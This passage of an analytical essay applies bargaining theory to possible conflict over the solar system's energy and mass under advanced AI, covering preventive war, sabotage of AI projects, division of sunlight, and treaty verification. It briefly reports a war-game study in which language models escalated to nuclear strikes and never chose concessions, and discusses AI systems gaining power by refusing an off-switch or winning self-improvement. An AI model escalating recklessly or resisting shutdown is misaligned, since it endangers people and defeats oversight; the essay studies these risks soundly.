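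If B could see what A was doing, A would gain nothing by arming, because B would attack and leave A with 4 instead of 5. Whether openness makes war more or less likely therefore depends partly on what causes the shift in power. Openness lets a rival deter a shift that A chooses, but if the shift comes from ordinary growth that A won't or can't stop, B only learns that it has limited time to act.

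Industry in space would fall somewhere between the two. A country that sends a self-copying factory to an asteroid may really be mining, but the same factory could later build weapons. The country can't easily give up the military potential without giving up the growth. Jordan Stone imagined hiding such a factory on the far side of the Sun. That would fit the argument about secret arming well, since the owner would reveal the factory only when it was too large to challenge.

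The fit is poorer in one respect, because a preventive attack needs a target and a rival that suspected a hidden factory might not know where to aim. It could strike the suspect's launch sites, laboratories or government instead, starting a war on Earth over a factory nobody had found. It could also send probes to look, which would be far cheaper. Rocket launches are hard to hide, so the worst period of doubt would probably be short. It might still be long enough to matter, because a factory that doubled in size every month would be eight times larger after three months.

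### When one side can no longer be held to its word

States keep many of their promises because a government that tears up a treaty may lose trade, allies and the trust of its neighbours. If advanced AI gave one state a decisive strategic advantage, its rivals could no longer punish it for breaking a treaty, and its existing treaties would last only as long as it chose to honour them.

In the earlier numbers, such a winner could take all 10 units next year at no cost, so B could not believe any promise to leave it a share. B could count only on this year's yield of 1. A rival with an even chance of winning today would fight, since war is worth 4 to it. If its chance were below 20%, war would be worth less than 1 and it would give in. The danger therefore comes from stronger rivals, though several weak ones that would each give in alone might together have a good enough chance to fight.

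B is frightened here more by A's inability to make binding promises than by the technology. If A could guarantee that it would share the proceeds of its AI and leave other countries alone, B would be far better off with that guarantee than with a nuclear war.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to respond with sabotage. If one state seems close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, the others are in danger whether that state succeeds or loses control of the system. They can secretly interfere with the AI's training, hack the project or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres. Because each state can do this to the others, none can expect a bid for sole control to succeed. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured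 destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

In Powell's terms, sabotage would keep the peace by slowing the shift in power, but only if B lost little by carrying it out. Suppose B could hold its chance of winning a war at 50% by sabotaging A every year, while receiving half of each year's yield. B would prefer this to war only if it lost less than 0.1 units a year through sabotage, because losing 1 unit in a single war is equivalent to losing 0.1 units every year for ever. B would lose even less if the threat of sabotage were enough to make A stop.

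The scheme needs both sides to agree on what counts as going too far. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states spell out in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and make them more transparent to rivals. Without a clear line, A could not tell whether a cyberattack was a limited warning or the start of a war. It would also be unclear how to apply the threat to a factory on Mercury, which might take months to reach.

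Sabotage also works only against projects that a rival can find and damage. An AI system that could run on many scattered computers would be harder to stop than one that needed a single huge data centre. As the work spread out, B might conclude that it had to act before sabotage stopped working.

If this reasoning is right, a war over the solar system would probably start before anyone had built much there. B's chances are best while A's advantage still consists of better software and a few new factories. The targets would then be laboratories, chip plants, data centres, power stations and launch sites, nearly all of them on Earth, so the governments involved might not describe the war as one over space.

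### Reasons to expect restraint

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in the RAND collection of papers *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about how dangerous a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be. AGI roughly means AI that can do a wide range of important work at least as well as people.

Fearon gives the most direct reply to the case for preventive war, arguing in the collection that AGI won't end the protection nuclear weapons give. North Korea has 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. To remove that protection, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would all have to work, and nobody could test the whole plan in advance. A threatened state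 could also add decoys, or hide weapons at sea, in distant orbits or inside the attacker's own country.

Missile defence would face similar trouble, and even a perfect shield would not stop a bomb smuggled in by ship or truck. Fearon concludes that a state that falls behind in AI has less to fear than people usually argue, and that fear of falling behind doesn't justify attacking a rival's AI projects. He accepts that efforts to keep nuclear forces safe could start dangerous arms races.

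In Powell's model, Fearon's argument means that B's position next year is much better than battlefield odds suggest, because A still could not conquer it. But nuclear weapons protect a homeland better than they protect a claim to Mercury. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the stake can outbid a stronger rival. B would have to care enough about sunlight it had never collected to risk its cities. If B mainly wanted safety and comfort, it might let A have most of space and stay at peace. If B valued resources linearly, safety at home would be worth very little compared with the share of the solar system it would lose.

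A leader could also become harder to deter. As long as A's people and government are on Earth, B can threaten them. An AI system that no longer depended on anything on Earth, or a ruler who cared only about factories elsewhere, would have less to lose from an attack there.

Mueller, in a paper for Kreps and colleagues, takes preventive attacks on AI projects more seriously, but gives reasons why China might not try to stop an American project. China could let the US pay for the hardest research, steal or copy the results, and then put them to use faster. Attacking American laboratories would destroy the research it hoped to learn from. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control and use a system built by a private company. And an attack could escalate into a major war.

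Mueller expects that integrating AGI into economies and armed forces would take more than a few years. That would slow the shift in power, making it easier to compensate a rival. Fearon likewise notes that a new weapon designed by an AI still needs factories, tests and trained crews. Both arguments are weaker if robots build the factories and output doubles every year or faster.

Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs about AI will matter more than its real abilities. A government that wrongly thought its rival was months from total dominance could attack, while one that failed to notice a real shift would miss its chance to attack. Mueller groups the ways to prevent an attack into three kinds: making it unlikely to work, threatening to punish it, and rewarding restraint. Punishment is hardest to threaten against secret sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to blame. A cheap cyberattack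 may be worth trying even if it will probably fail, so making success unlikely won't always prevent one.

Kreps and Brundage also disagree in the collection about whether a faster race is safer. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody can tell how close a rival is, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage answers that racing makes companies and governments cut corners on safety, and that a state could strike if it feared its rival was about to neutralise its deterrent. Powell's model partly supports both. A faster shift in power is harder to compensate for, but it also gives a rival less time to notice it and organise an attack. The danger is greatest when the shift is too fast to bargain over but slow enough for the rival to see it coming.

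### Simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how AI systems handle such situations. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

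Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Random accidents sometimes made an action more severe than the model had intended, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

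In two of the seven scenarios, a rising power challenges a declining one. Payne reports that the aggressors escalated faster in these games and that the declining powers often said they were acting to protect their reputation. In all of these games, he found models reasoning that they had to act before an opportunity closed or the balance shifted. GPT-5.2 lost every one it played and never went beyond a limited nuclear strike.

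This is weak evidence for the theory of preventive war. Nine of the 21 games had no deadline, and at least three of those used a different scenario, so probably no more than six games were about rising powers. The instructions also told the players who was rising, who was declining, and what would happen if they backed down. In one explanation for acting boldly, Claude repeated the phrase "this opportunity may not come again" and attributed it to the scenario. A model trained on a lot of strategic writing may simply have recognised the story it was supposed to act out.

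The games with deadlines resemble Powell's problem more closely. In one scenario, whoever controlled more territory after 15 turns won a whole mining concession and the other side got nothing, so a player that was behind had little to lose by escalating near the end. B is in the same position when next year will leave it with nothing. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and six of eight with one. Its median peak on Payne's escalation scale rose from 175, which means moving nuclear weapons forward, to 900, which falls between threatening a strategic strike and giving a final warning. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different stories, so he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

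At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the tournament's games, and no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Real governments have lost wars without using nuclear weapons and have made many concessions, so the models were a poor imitation of states. They had no voters, generals or allies who could refuse, and the destruction of a city did them no harm. The rules also counted one side's gain as the other's loss and rewarded territory, so there was little to gain from compromise.

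The results are more relevant to governments that might ask such systems for advice. Payne notes that armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support. An AI adviser that seemed restrained in ordinary exercises could give very different advice once a government told it that time was running out.

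## Whether the solar system can be split

In the examples so far, A and B could divide the prize in any proportion. Many real prizes can be divided only into large pieces, and some, such as the Spanish throne, can't be divided at all. A bargaining range doesn't help rivals if none of the possible divisions falls inside it.

### How fine the pieces must be

In the original example, both sides prefer peace if A gets more than 0.50 but less than 0.75 of the prize. If one side must get the whole prize, the other gets nothing and does better by fighting. Splitting the prize into four equal pieces doesn't work either. Two pieces give A exactly 0.50 and three give it exactly 0.75, so one side always does no better than it would in a war. With five equal pieces, A can take three and B two, which both prefer to war. In general, if each piece is smaller than the two sides' combined war costs, a + b,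 some division will fall inside the range whatever each side's odds of winning.

A larger prize must therefore be divided into smaller pieces. If the prize is a thousand times larger and the combined costs fall to 0.00025, the rivals need more than 4,000 equal pieces to be sure of finding a deal.

Two actors can divide sunlight down to the watt and matter down to the tonne. Dividing by whole bodies is much coarser, because a few bodies hold much of the mass. The asteroid belt has more than a million asteroids over a kilometre across, but the largest, Ceres, holds over a third of the belt's mass. Jupiter holds about 70% of the mass of all the planets.

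The Moon's south pole would be harder to split. The Sun there stays close to the horizon, so a few ridges and crater rims are lit more than 80% of the time, while nearby crater floors in permanent shadow probably hold ice. The best-lit ground may cover only a few square kilometres, and a tall row of solar panels would shade its neighbours for part of each month. Two states could still run one power station on a ridge and split its output. Sharing the ridge as a secure position would be harder, because a safety zone a few hundred metres wide around one state's base could cover the whole peak.

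### Why nobody can own a slice of the sky

Rivals cannot divide sunlight by giving each actor a fixed sector of the sky as seen from the Sun, because orbiting collectors would not stay in their owners' sectors. The plane of every orbit passes through the Sun, so a collector on a circular orbit spends half its time on each side of any other plane through the Sun. If A owned the northern half of the sky and B the southern half, A's collectors at Earth's distance would spend six months of every year in B's half.

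The sectors could turn with the collectors, but collectors at different distances from the Sun move at different speeds. One at Mercury's distance orbits the Sun in 88 days and overtakes one at Earth's distance about every 116 days. A mirror could hover over one spot if the pressure of sunlight balanced the Sun's gravity, but it would have to weigh less than about 1.5 grams per square metre, roughly a fiftieth of the weight of office paper. Generating equipment would probably make it too heavy.

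Collectors can also shade each other. The area needed to catch a given share of the Sun's output grows with the square of the distance from the Sun, so a swarm at a tenth of Earth's distance needs only a hundredth of the area. An actor with little material could therefore move in front of a rival with more, which might respond by moving closer still. Heat would limit how close they could get. A thin black sheet facing the Sun would reach about 58 °C at Earth's distance and about 770 °C at a tenth of it, which is above aluminium's melting point of 660 °C.

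If A's inner swarm blocked 60% of the Sun's light, B could collect the other 40% only by surrounding the Sun completely. That would take two and a half times as many collectors as B would need to gather the same amount of light without A's swarm in the way. B could also catch the waste heat from A's machines, but this heat would be at a lower temperature than sunlight, so B could get less work from each unit of energy.

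Rivals could divide the solar system in several units, and each solves a different part of the problem:

| Unit | What an actor receives | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captured energy | A share of the Sun's output, wherever its collectors orbit | Allows any fraction | Rivals must measure how much each collects, and the outer swarm still costs more |
| Orbital shells | All orbits between two distances from the Sun | Makes it easy to tell whose collector is whose, and reduces collisions | The holder of the inner shell can take all the light |
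| Whole bodies | Mercury, the Moon or particular asteroids | Gives clear borders that rivals can watch | The bodies are few and unequal, and owning them settles nothing about sunlight |

A workable treaty would probably combine these methods, for example by setting quotas of captured energy, using shells to keep the swarms apart, and counting material in tonnes. The actor in the inner shell could compensate the other with power, or with material for the extra collectors the outer shell needs. Shading would matter little at first, since a swarm a thousandth of full size dims the light behind it by only 0.1% on average. The rivals could therefore agree on quotas long before anyone had to give up energy to meet them.

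### When the stake is who rules

Rivals may care less about collectors than about who has final authority or whose values shape the future. Sole rule is indivisible by definition, because two actors can't both have a decisive strategic advantage. But they can agree that neither will have it, and divide most of what sole rule would have brought.

A split is harder to agree on if an actor objects to what happens in its rival's territory. A might think B would use its energy for something abhorrent and so count each unit in B's hands as a loss of h units to itself. If B feels the same about A, the bargaining range narrows from a + b to (a + b)/(1 + h). With h equal to 1, the range in the original example shrinks from 0.50–0.75 to 0.55–0.675. The range never closes, however large h is, but small misjudgements of the odds become more dangerous. B could reduce A's objection by giving up the practice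 A hates most in return for a larger share.

Research on holy places helps explain how a stake comes to seem impossible to split. Governments can exchange, divide or pay compensation for mineral deposits and farmland. Dumper's *Managing Contested Holy Sites* describes holy sites as "non-fungible", a term borrowed from the political scientist Ron Hassner. Hassner traces the difficulty to what believers hold to be true about a place. Stacie Goddard, whose examples in *Uncommon Ground* (2006) include Jerusalem, Ireland, Kosovo and Kashmir, traces it to how negotiators justify their claims. They choose their arguments for tactical reasons, but some arguments let each side recognise the other's claim as legitimate, while others trap both sides in positions they can't easily leave.

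If Goddard is right, governments could make the solar system indivisible by justifying their claims carelessly. If a government claimed a share of Mercury based on its population or its investment, its rival could accept the principle and argue about the size of the share. But a government that told its citizens the Sun was their nation's destiny would find it hard to justify to them a settlement that gave it only 60%.

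The anthropologist Richard Sosis argues in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* that holiness need not rule out compromise over land. He agrees that people can rarely divide a shrine or a sacred object, but argues that they think of sacred land more abstractly, so their idea of it need not match any exact border. From 1972, successive Israeli governments proclaimed Gaza eternally united with Israel, yet Israel handed its governance to the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1993 and removed its settlements in 2005. The case is evidence that governments can give up land they have claimed forever, but not that doing so brings peace, since the conflict continued. Sosis also reports an objection by the political scientist Monica Toft, who sees no reason to think that something people have made indivisible is easier to divide than something indivisible by nature.

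Space is probably more like sacred land than like a shrine. The Moon may be a partial exception. The Navajo Nation regards it as sacred, and in 2023 objected to a commercial plan to land human remains there.

### Payments and lotteries

In the original example, A could take an indivisible prize by paying B something worth between 0.25 and 0.50 of the prize's value. Fearon notes that princes once bought and sold land freely, that the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and that President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts.

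Such arrangements often fail in practice. Having two kings take turns on the Spanish throne would have broken too many conventions, and nationalism has made land harder to trade than it was in the eighteenth century. Fearon blames these failures mostly on other causes, often domestic politics, rather than the stakes themselves. In his summary of the theory, he names "essentially just two mechanisms" that can lead rational states to war, and indivisibility is not one of them. The solar system adds another difficulty, since nothing A owns on Earth is worth a quarter of it. A would have to pay B in future energy, and B would have to trust A to deliver it.

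Powell's proposed lottery needs no payment. If the rivals in the original example drew lots with the same odds as a war instead of fighting, the draw would be worth 0.60 to A and 0.40 to B, compared with 0.50 and 0.25 for war. Powell compares this to a contract dispute in which both parties prefer binding arbitration to a trial because it gives them similar chances at a lower cost. The argument also holds for actors who enjoy risk, but both sides must agree on the odds, since otherwise they would argue about how to weight the draw.

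The side that loses the draw gets nothing, while war would still be worth 0.50 to A or 0.25 to B. The loser would rather fight than keep its word, and both sides know this before they draw. Powell therefore treats indivisibility as a commitment problem instead of a separate cause of war.

He is right about the logic, but it still matters a great deal whether the rivals can split a prize. After a split of 0.60 and 0.40, each side holds more than it could expect from a war, so neither gains by attacking while the odds stay the same. If they draw lots for the whole prize instead, whichever side loses has a reason to attack. Cautious actors, like those in Moorhouse's example, would also value a lottery much less than an equal split.

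Indivisibility therefore gives rivals little reason to fight over sunlight or mass, which they can split finely. It remains a serious problem if they insist that one of them must rule the whole. They could draw lots, but the loser would have to submit to a winner that nobody could hold to any terms. They would do better to agree that neither will rule the whole and then bargain over shares.

### Shares that make their holder stronger

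A side can also use energy and mass to take more of both and to make weapons, so giving up part of its share today will weaken it in the next round of talks. Strategic territory has the same property. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the Six-Day War of 1967.

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled this kind of contest. In each round A announces a new division of territory, and B either accepts it or goes to war, which eliminates the loser. A's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous round. Fearon proved that B won't fight, even though every concession invites another, provided that small changes in territory produce only small changes in the odds of winning. Under that condition, A can always make a demand modest enough that B does as well by accepting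 as by fighting. A prefers making that demand to starting a war, because A keeps what the war would have destroyed.

In the earlier example of a rising power, the prize yields 1 unit a year and next year counts for 0.9 as much as this one. Suppose now that A's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, which starts at half. War is then worth 4 to B, as before. If A demands one more percentage point, B keeps 0.49 this year and can still fight next year, when war will be worth 3.9. Accepting is worth 0.49 + 0.9 × 3.9 = 4, the same as fighting, so B gives way. The same thing happens every year, and after fifty years B has nothing left. If territory had no effect on power, A could demand ten more points at once but would never get any more after that.

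Peace can therefore mean that one side slowly disappears. Fearon calls this "salami tactics", a phrase from the economist Thomas Schelling. The side that starts ahead gradually absorbs the other if a small lead in territory brings a large military advantage, but if the advantage is small, the two sides move towards a stable division. For example, when each extra point of territory adds only half a point to A's chance of winning, A's share rises from 50% towards 70% but no further. B then holds 30% of the territory but would win a war 40% of the time, so A can't safely demand more. A does so well partly because it makes all the demands in this version. Fearon found the same broad pattern for any bargaining procedure that lets both sides choose war in each round, as long as the division keeps moving in one direction.

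War becomes possible when a concession can shift power abruptly. Fearon imagines two states on either side of a river, where a state that loses its own bank can't defend its capital. One may fight rather than give up even a strip of its bank, because its rival can't commit to stopping there. Territory that can only be divided into large pieces has a similar effect, since even the smallest concession then shifts power abruptly. In Fearon's model, very patient rivals who bargain over large pieces keep the peace when they are evenly matched or extremely unequal, and fight when the imbalance is moderate.

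Powell objects that even a tiny jump in power can cause war in this model only because very patient actors hardly notice a one-time loss. If war instead destroys a fixed fraction of the prize, a jump can cause war only if it exceeds the threshold he derived for other shifts in power, which is about 11 percentage points when war would destroy a tenth of the prize.

A growing swarm resembles the smooth case in that one more collector among billions hardly changes either side's odds. But the swarm also grows while negotiators talk. Suppose A and B start equal, each side's odds match its share of their combined industry, and a war would destroy a tenth of the prize. If A's industry doubles every year while B's stands still, A's chance of winning rises by 11 points, slightly more than the share war would destroy, in about eight months. If A's industry doubles every month, the same rise takes about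 20 days. Negotiators who met once a year would face a sudden jump at every meeting, even though the growth between meetings was smooth.

Unequal growth causes this problem. Two swarms that double at the same rate stay in the same proportion, so a treaty that fixed each side's share of the total as both grew would keep their relative power steady. A treaty that gave Mercury to A and the asteroid belt to B would shift power toward A, because Mercury has nearly 140 times as much mass. If both started with similar swarms, A could double about seven more times after B had run out of material.

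Some concessions would shift power in one large step, however often the rivals met. Examples are handing over the only factory able to copy itself and giving up the only launch sites. Goldstein describes similar cases between people and AI systems, in which a system becomes weaker by accepting an off-switch or stronger by winning the right to improve itself. He sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because even limited improvement shifts power somewhat. Fearon's result is more encouraging, since rivals can bargain over small shifts, perhaps by agreeing on a monthly limit on the system's computing power. An off-switch is harder to divide, because it either works or it doesn't.

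### Lines that both sides can see

Salami tactics succeed because nobody can credibly threaten war over a thin enough slice. A conspicuous line makes the threat more believable, since both sides will regard any crossing as a breach. Schelling called such a solution a focal point, which people converge on without discussion because it stands out. In Goldstein's example, players win a prize if they all name the same number above zero, and most choose 1. Schelling thought coastlines had helped to limit wars in the same way: "Except at the water's edge, all movement is a matter of degree."

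Goldstein uses a simple game to show why such lines matter. Two enemies can each fight a limited war or a total one. Each gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is the better choice only if a side thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same, and a line that both recognise can give them that confidence.

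An equal split of the solar system would stand out more than a 61.3% share, as would a division by whole planets or a ban on collectors inside Mercury's orbit. But these obvious lines don't depend on how strong each side is. If A had an 80% chance of winning and the war costs were unchanged, it would reject any share below 0.70, so insisting on equal halves would lead to war. Three-quarters for A might then be the best round number available.

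Goldstein worries that people and AI systems would have few obvious lines in common, because the familiar limits on war concern cities, civilians and borders, which an AI system may not have. He suggests giving AI systems territory of their own. Two rival states would already share these limits. An AI system that had learned from human writing would probably know which lines people find obvious, but it might not expect anyone to respect them.

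Rivals have divided places they had not yet reached. In 1494, two years after Columbus first crossed the Atlantic, Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, which gave Portugal new lands east of a line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands and gave Spain those to the west. Neither knew what it was giving up, and the eastern part of Brazil turned out to be on Portugal's side. Navigators couldn't measure longitude accurately, so when the two powers reached the Moluccas (the Spice Islands) from opposite directions, both claimed them. Portugal settled the dispute in 1529 by paying Spain 350,000 ducats, the kind of side payment Fearon described.

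France and England never accepted the division and founded colonies of their own. The peoples of the Americas had no part in the treaty. Over the following century or so, disease, conquest and forced labour killed most of them. The treaty did not cause these deaths, but it helped settle which peoples Spain and Portugal could each conquer without interference from the other.

The partition of Africa went faster. Fourteen governments, none of them African, met in Berlin in 1884–85 to agree on rules for claiming territory. They drew few borders, but they required any power that claimed a new stretch of coast to notify the others and establish its authority there, which rewarded speed. European states held about a tenth of the continent in 1870 and about nine-tenths by 1914, and they settled most of the borders by treaty with one another. British and French forces confronted each other at Fashoda,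 in Sudan, in 1898, but France withdrew, and the colonial powers did not go to war with one another over the partition before 1914.

They did make war on Africans. German troops killed most of the Herero people, in what is now Namibia, between 1904 and 1908. Historians usually estimate that forced labour, famine and disease killed millions of people in the Congo, which the powers had recognised as the personal possession of King Leopold II of Belgium.

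Nobody lives on Mercury or the asteroids, so dividing space would not expose anyone there to conquest. But countries without rockets would find the sunlight already divided among others. They could also lose some of the sunlight that reaches them, because a swarm inside Earth's orbit would shade Earth unless its owners left a gap. Losing about 2% of its sunlight would cool Earth roughly as much as doubling carbon dioxide would warm it.

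## Whether AI could verify that a division is kept

Rivals in space could measure positions very precisely, which the navigators who reached the Moluccas could not. The rivals would have more trouble with growth, because a small breach could double in size many times before anyone objected.

Verification means checking, by methods the other side accepts, that each side is keeping an agreement. A treaty that set quotas of captured energy and counted material in tonnes would need several different checks:

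| What rivals would check | How | How far the methods have come |
|---|---|---|
| Launches and mass leaving Earth | Satellites that detect rocket exhaust; weighing cargo before launch | Armed forces use the satellites; no space treaty requires weighing |
| Mining and the growth of industry | Cameras in orbit around the mined body; sensors in factories | Probes have mapped Mercury and several asteroids; nobody has monitored a mine in space |
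| Collector area and captured energy | Infrared telescopes | Astronomers use them to find asteroids, not collectors |
| Weapons that look like industrial equipment | Inspection craft; sensors on site | Craft have inspected objects near Earth |
| AI systems that run the industry | Monitoring chips, power use and data traffic | Some parts work in tests; engineers are building a pilot |

Launches are the easiest activity to count. The United States has watched for the heat of missile launches from orbit since the early 1970s. Observers can work out the maximum mass of a rocket's cargo from its type and flight path, but not what the cargo is. Counting launches becomes less useful over time, because a self-copying factory that has left Earth needs few further deliveries.

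The mines and factories could be inspected much as nuclear sites are. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that treaties commit all but ten states not to acquire nuclear weapons. States declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and international inspectors regularly visit to measure it, check the layout of the buildings and monitor them. The owner of a mine on Mercury could likewise declare its tonnage and let inspection robots weigh the ore. But inspectors can only audit the sites they know about, so someone also has to look for undeclared ones.

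Rivals could check each other's energy use without relying on declarations. A square kilometre of collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun catches up to 1.36 gigawatts. Nearly all of that energy eventually turns into heat, which machines in a vacuum can shed only by radiating it, mostly as infrared light. A rival with good infrared telescopes could estimate how much energy an industry was using and compare it with the quota. If the owner beamed some of the energy elsewhere, the heat would appear where the machines used it.

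### Could a factory hide in space?

Jordan Stone suggested that a first mover could disguise its collectors as mining equipment, turn them edge-on to Earth or work on the far side of the Sun. Turning them edge-on would not work in the asteroid belt, because a collector has to face the Sun. From the middle of the belt, 2.7 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, Earth and the Sun never appear more than about 22 degrees apart, so a working collector there always shows Earth at least 93% of its area. A working collector could be edge-on to Earth only inside Earth's orbit, and then only briefly on each pass.

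An asteroid's own warmth would hide an industry's heat better. A dark asteroid one kilometre wide in the belt absorbs about 150 megawatts of sunlight and radiates it as heat. If collectors beside it caught another 10 megawatts, the total would rise by 7%, which an astronomer might attribute to the asteroid's shape or colour. The total would double once the collectors covered 0.8 square kilometres. Collectors that started at 1,000 square metres would reach that area after nearly ten doublings, which would take about ten months if the industry doubled every month and ten years if it doubled every year.

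By then the cheat would have gained little. At one kilogram per square metre, its collectors would weigh about 800 tonnes and would need 58 more doublings to match the mass of Mercury. The cheat could hide for another ten doublings by spreading the work over a thousand such asteroids. The heat calculation supports Stone's own doubt that such concealment would work for long, but it shows that a fast-growing industry could be very large within a few years of becoming detectable.

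The far side of the Sun is a better hiding place, because telescopes can't safely point near the Sun. NEO Surveyor, an infrared telescope that NASA plans to launch in 2027 to find dangerous asteroids, will point no closer than 45 degrees to the Sun. From near Earth, that leaves half of Earth's orbit out of view. An asteroid in the middle of the belt will be out of view for about five months in every fifteen or sixteen. Mercury never appears more than 28 degrees from the Sun, so NEO Surveyor will never observe the planet most likely to supply the material for a Dyson swarm.

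Other instruments can fill some of these gaps. The SOHO solar observatory, which blocks out the Sun's disc, has recorded more than 5,000 comets passing close to the Sun. NASA's MESSENGER probe mapped Mercury from orbit between 2011 and 2015. But none of these craft was used to look for factories, and military tracking networks concentrate on satellites near Earth. Objects can also be misidentified even when nobody is trying to hide them. In January 2025 the Minor Planet Center, which keeps the official list of asteroids, announced a new asteroid and withdrew the announcement the next day because the object was the Tesla car that SpaceX had launched in 2018.

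So Stone's plan might work today, but mainly because nobody is looking. Four telescopes like NEO Surveyor, spaced evenly around Earth's orbit, would see all of that orbit, and a craft circling Mercury could watch the planet. NASA budgeted about $1.2 billion for NEO Surveyor, so the whole network might cost several billion. A careful cheat could collect sunlight with mirrors and radiate its waste heat north and south, away from telescopes in the plane of the planets, so at least one telescope would have to watch from above that plane. A rule against interference would also help. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them.

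AI would be most useful for sorting through the data. In 2025 the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile announced that its software had found 2,104 unknown asteroids in about ten hours of observations. A more capable system could compare the heat, brightness and path of every known object with those of ordinary rock. Nobody has built such a system to look for disguised industry, and it would raise false alarms. If it checked a million asteroids and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, rivals would have a hundred ordinary asteroids to investigate. Probes took more than two years to reach the asteroid Bennu and three and a half to reach Ryugu, so inspection craft would have to be waiting in space already.

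### Telling tools from weapons

Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, warns that detailed rules for mobile AI-enabled devices face severe political challenges in sensitive areas such as weapons. Space adds a physical difficulty because any cargo container could be a weapon. A tonne of metal moving at 10 kilometres a second carries as much energy as 12 tonnes of TNT.

Light is easier to regulate. A mirror can't focus sunlight to a point over a long distance, because the Sun appears as a disc in the sky. At Earth's distance from the Sun, the patch of light a mirror casts is at least 1/107 as wide as its distance from the mirror, so a million kilometres away it would be more than 9,000 kilometres wide. At the same distance, a laser with a ten-metre mirror could focus its beam to a spot about 250 metres across. A treaty could therefore allow ordinary mirrors for industry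 and limit the size and power of lasers, which inspectors could check from nearby. Enormous numbers of mirrors could still be dangerous, but their owner couldn't hide them.

Spacecraft can inspect objects from nearby, at least around Earth. In 2024 ADRAS-J, a craft built by Astroscale, came within about 15 metres of a discarded Japanese rocket stage. But a craft that can get that close can also ram its target, so the owner of a factory might see an inspection as an attack. A bomb inside a storage tank would give off no heat that revealed it. Rivals could count collectors far more reliably than weapons, and each would have to assume that the other had hidden some weapons.

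### Watching the computers that run the industry

The AI that directs the factories may matter more than the factories, since it could redesign a mine as an arsenal within days. That AI needs a great deal of computing power, which *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations brief by scientific advisers, identifies as one of the most promising things to monitor.

The most demanding plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. The agreement, led by the US and China, would ban training any AI system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. Some near-frontier models of 2025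 took only a few times more than the upper limit.

Under the agreement, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000, outside monitored buildings. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The agreement would also restrict research, because better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a banned system would need less than half a percent as much after five years. To enforce the research restrictions, governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

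The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* (2026), subtitled *Plan A*, would let AI development continue under joint supervision. Its creators present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's writing, the US and China would take joint control of the supply of chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. They would also trace the chips already sold and move them into data centres that both sides can audit.

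The Plan A team estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a cheat using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that the team disagreed about covert projects and remains very uncertain. The monitoring equipment would take one to two years to prepare, and *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) reports that it would add about 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. The team puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%.

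Plan A also limits economic growth, which makes it more like a division of the solar system. If the US economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of the US economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years. To prevent this, the scenario confines AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitor and caps it at one doubling a year. Space could be such a zone, and a treaty could limit how fast each side's industry there grew.

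Several of these checks would lose their value in space. Governments can trace chips because so few factories make them, but a self-copying industry on Mercury would eventually make its own. Interviews and whistleblowers would help little where machines did the work. Scher and colleagues focus on stopping developers from training dangerous systems, and they concede that once such a system exists, governments would also have to control its use, which would require more invasive checks. A division of the solar system would begin at that later stage, because an industry in space would already be using very capable AI.

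Most of the verification technology remains unproven. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven rely on on-site inspectors, but only four include checks built into the chips, and only four include separate devices to monitor them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter outside the chips can detect when a data centre that claims to be running finished models is secretly training a new one. Like an infrared telescope, the meter infers what machines are doing from their energy use, so it needs no access to their data.

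### Inspectors that answer only yes or no

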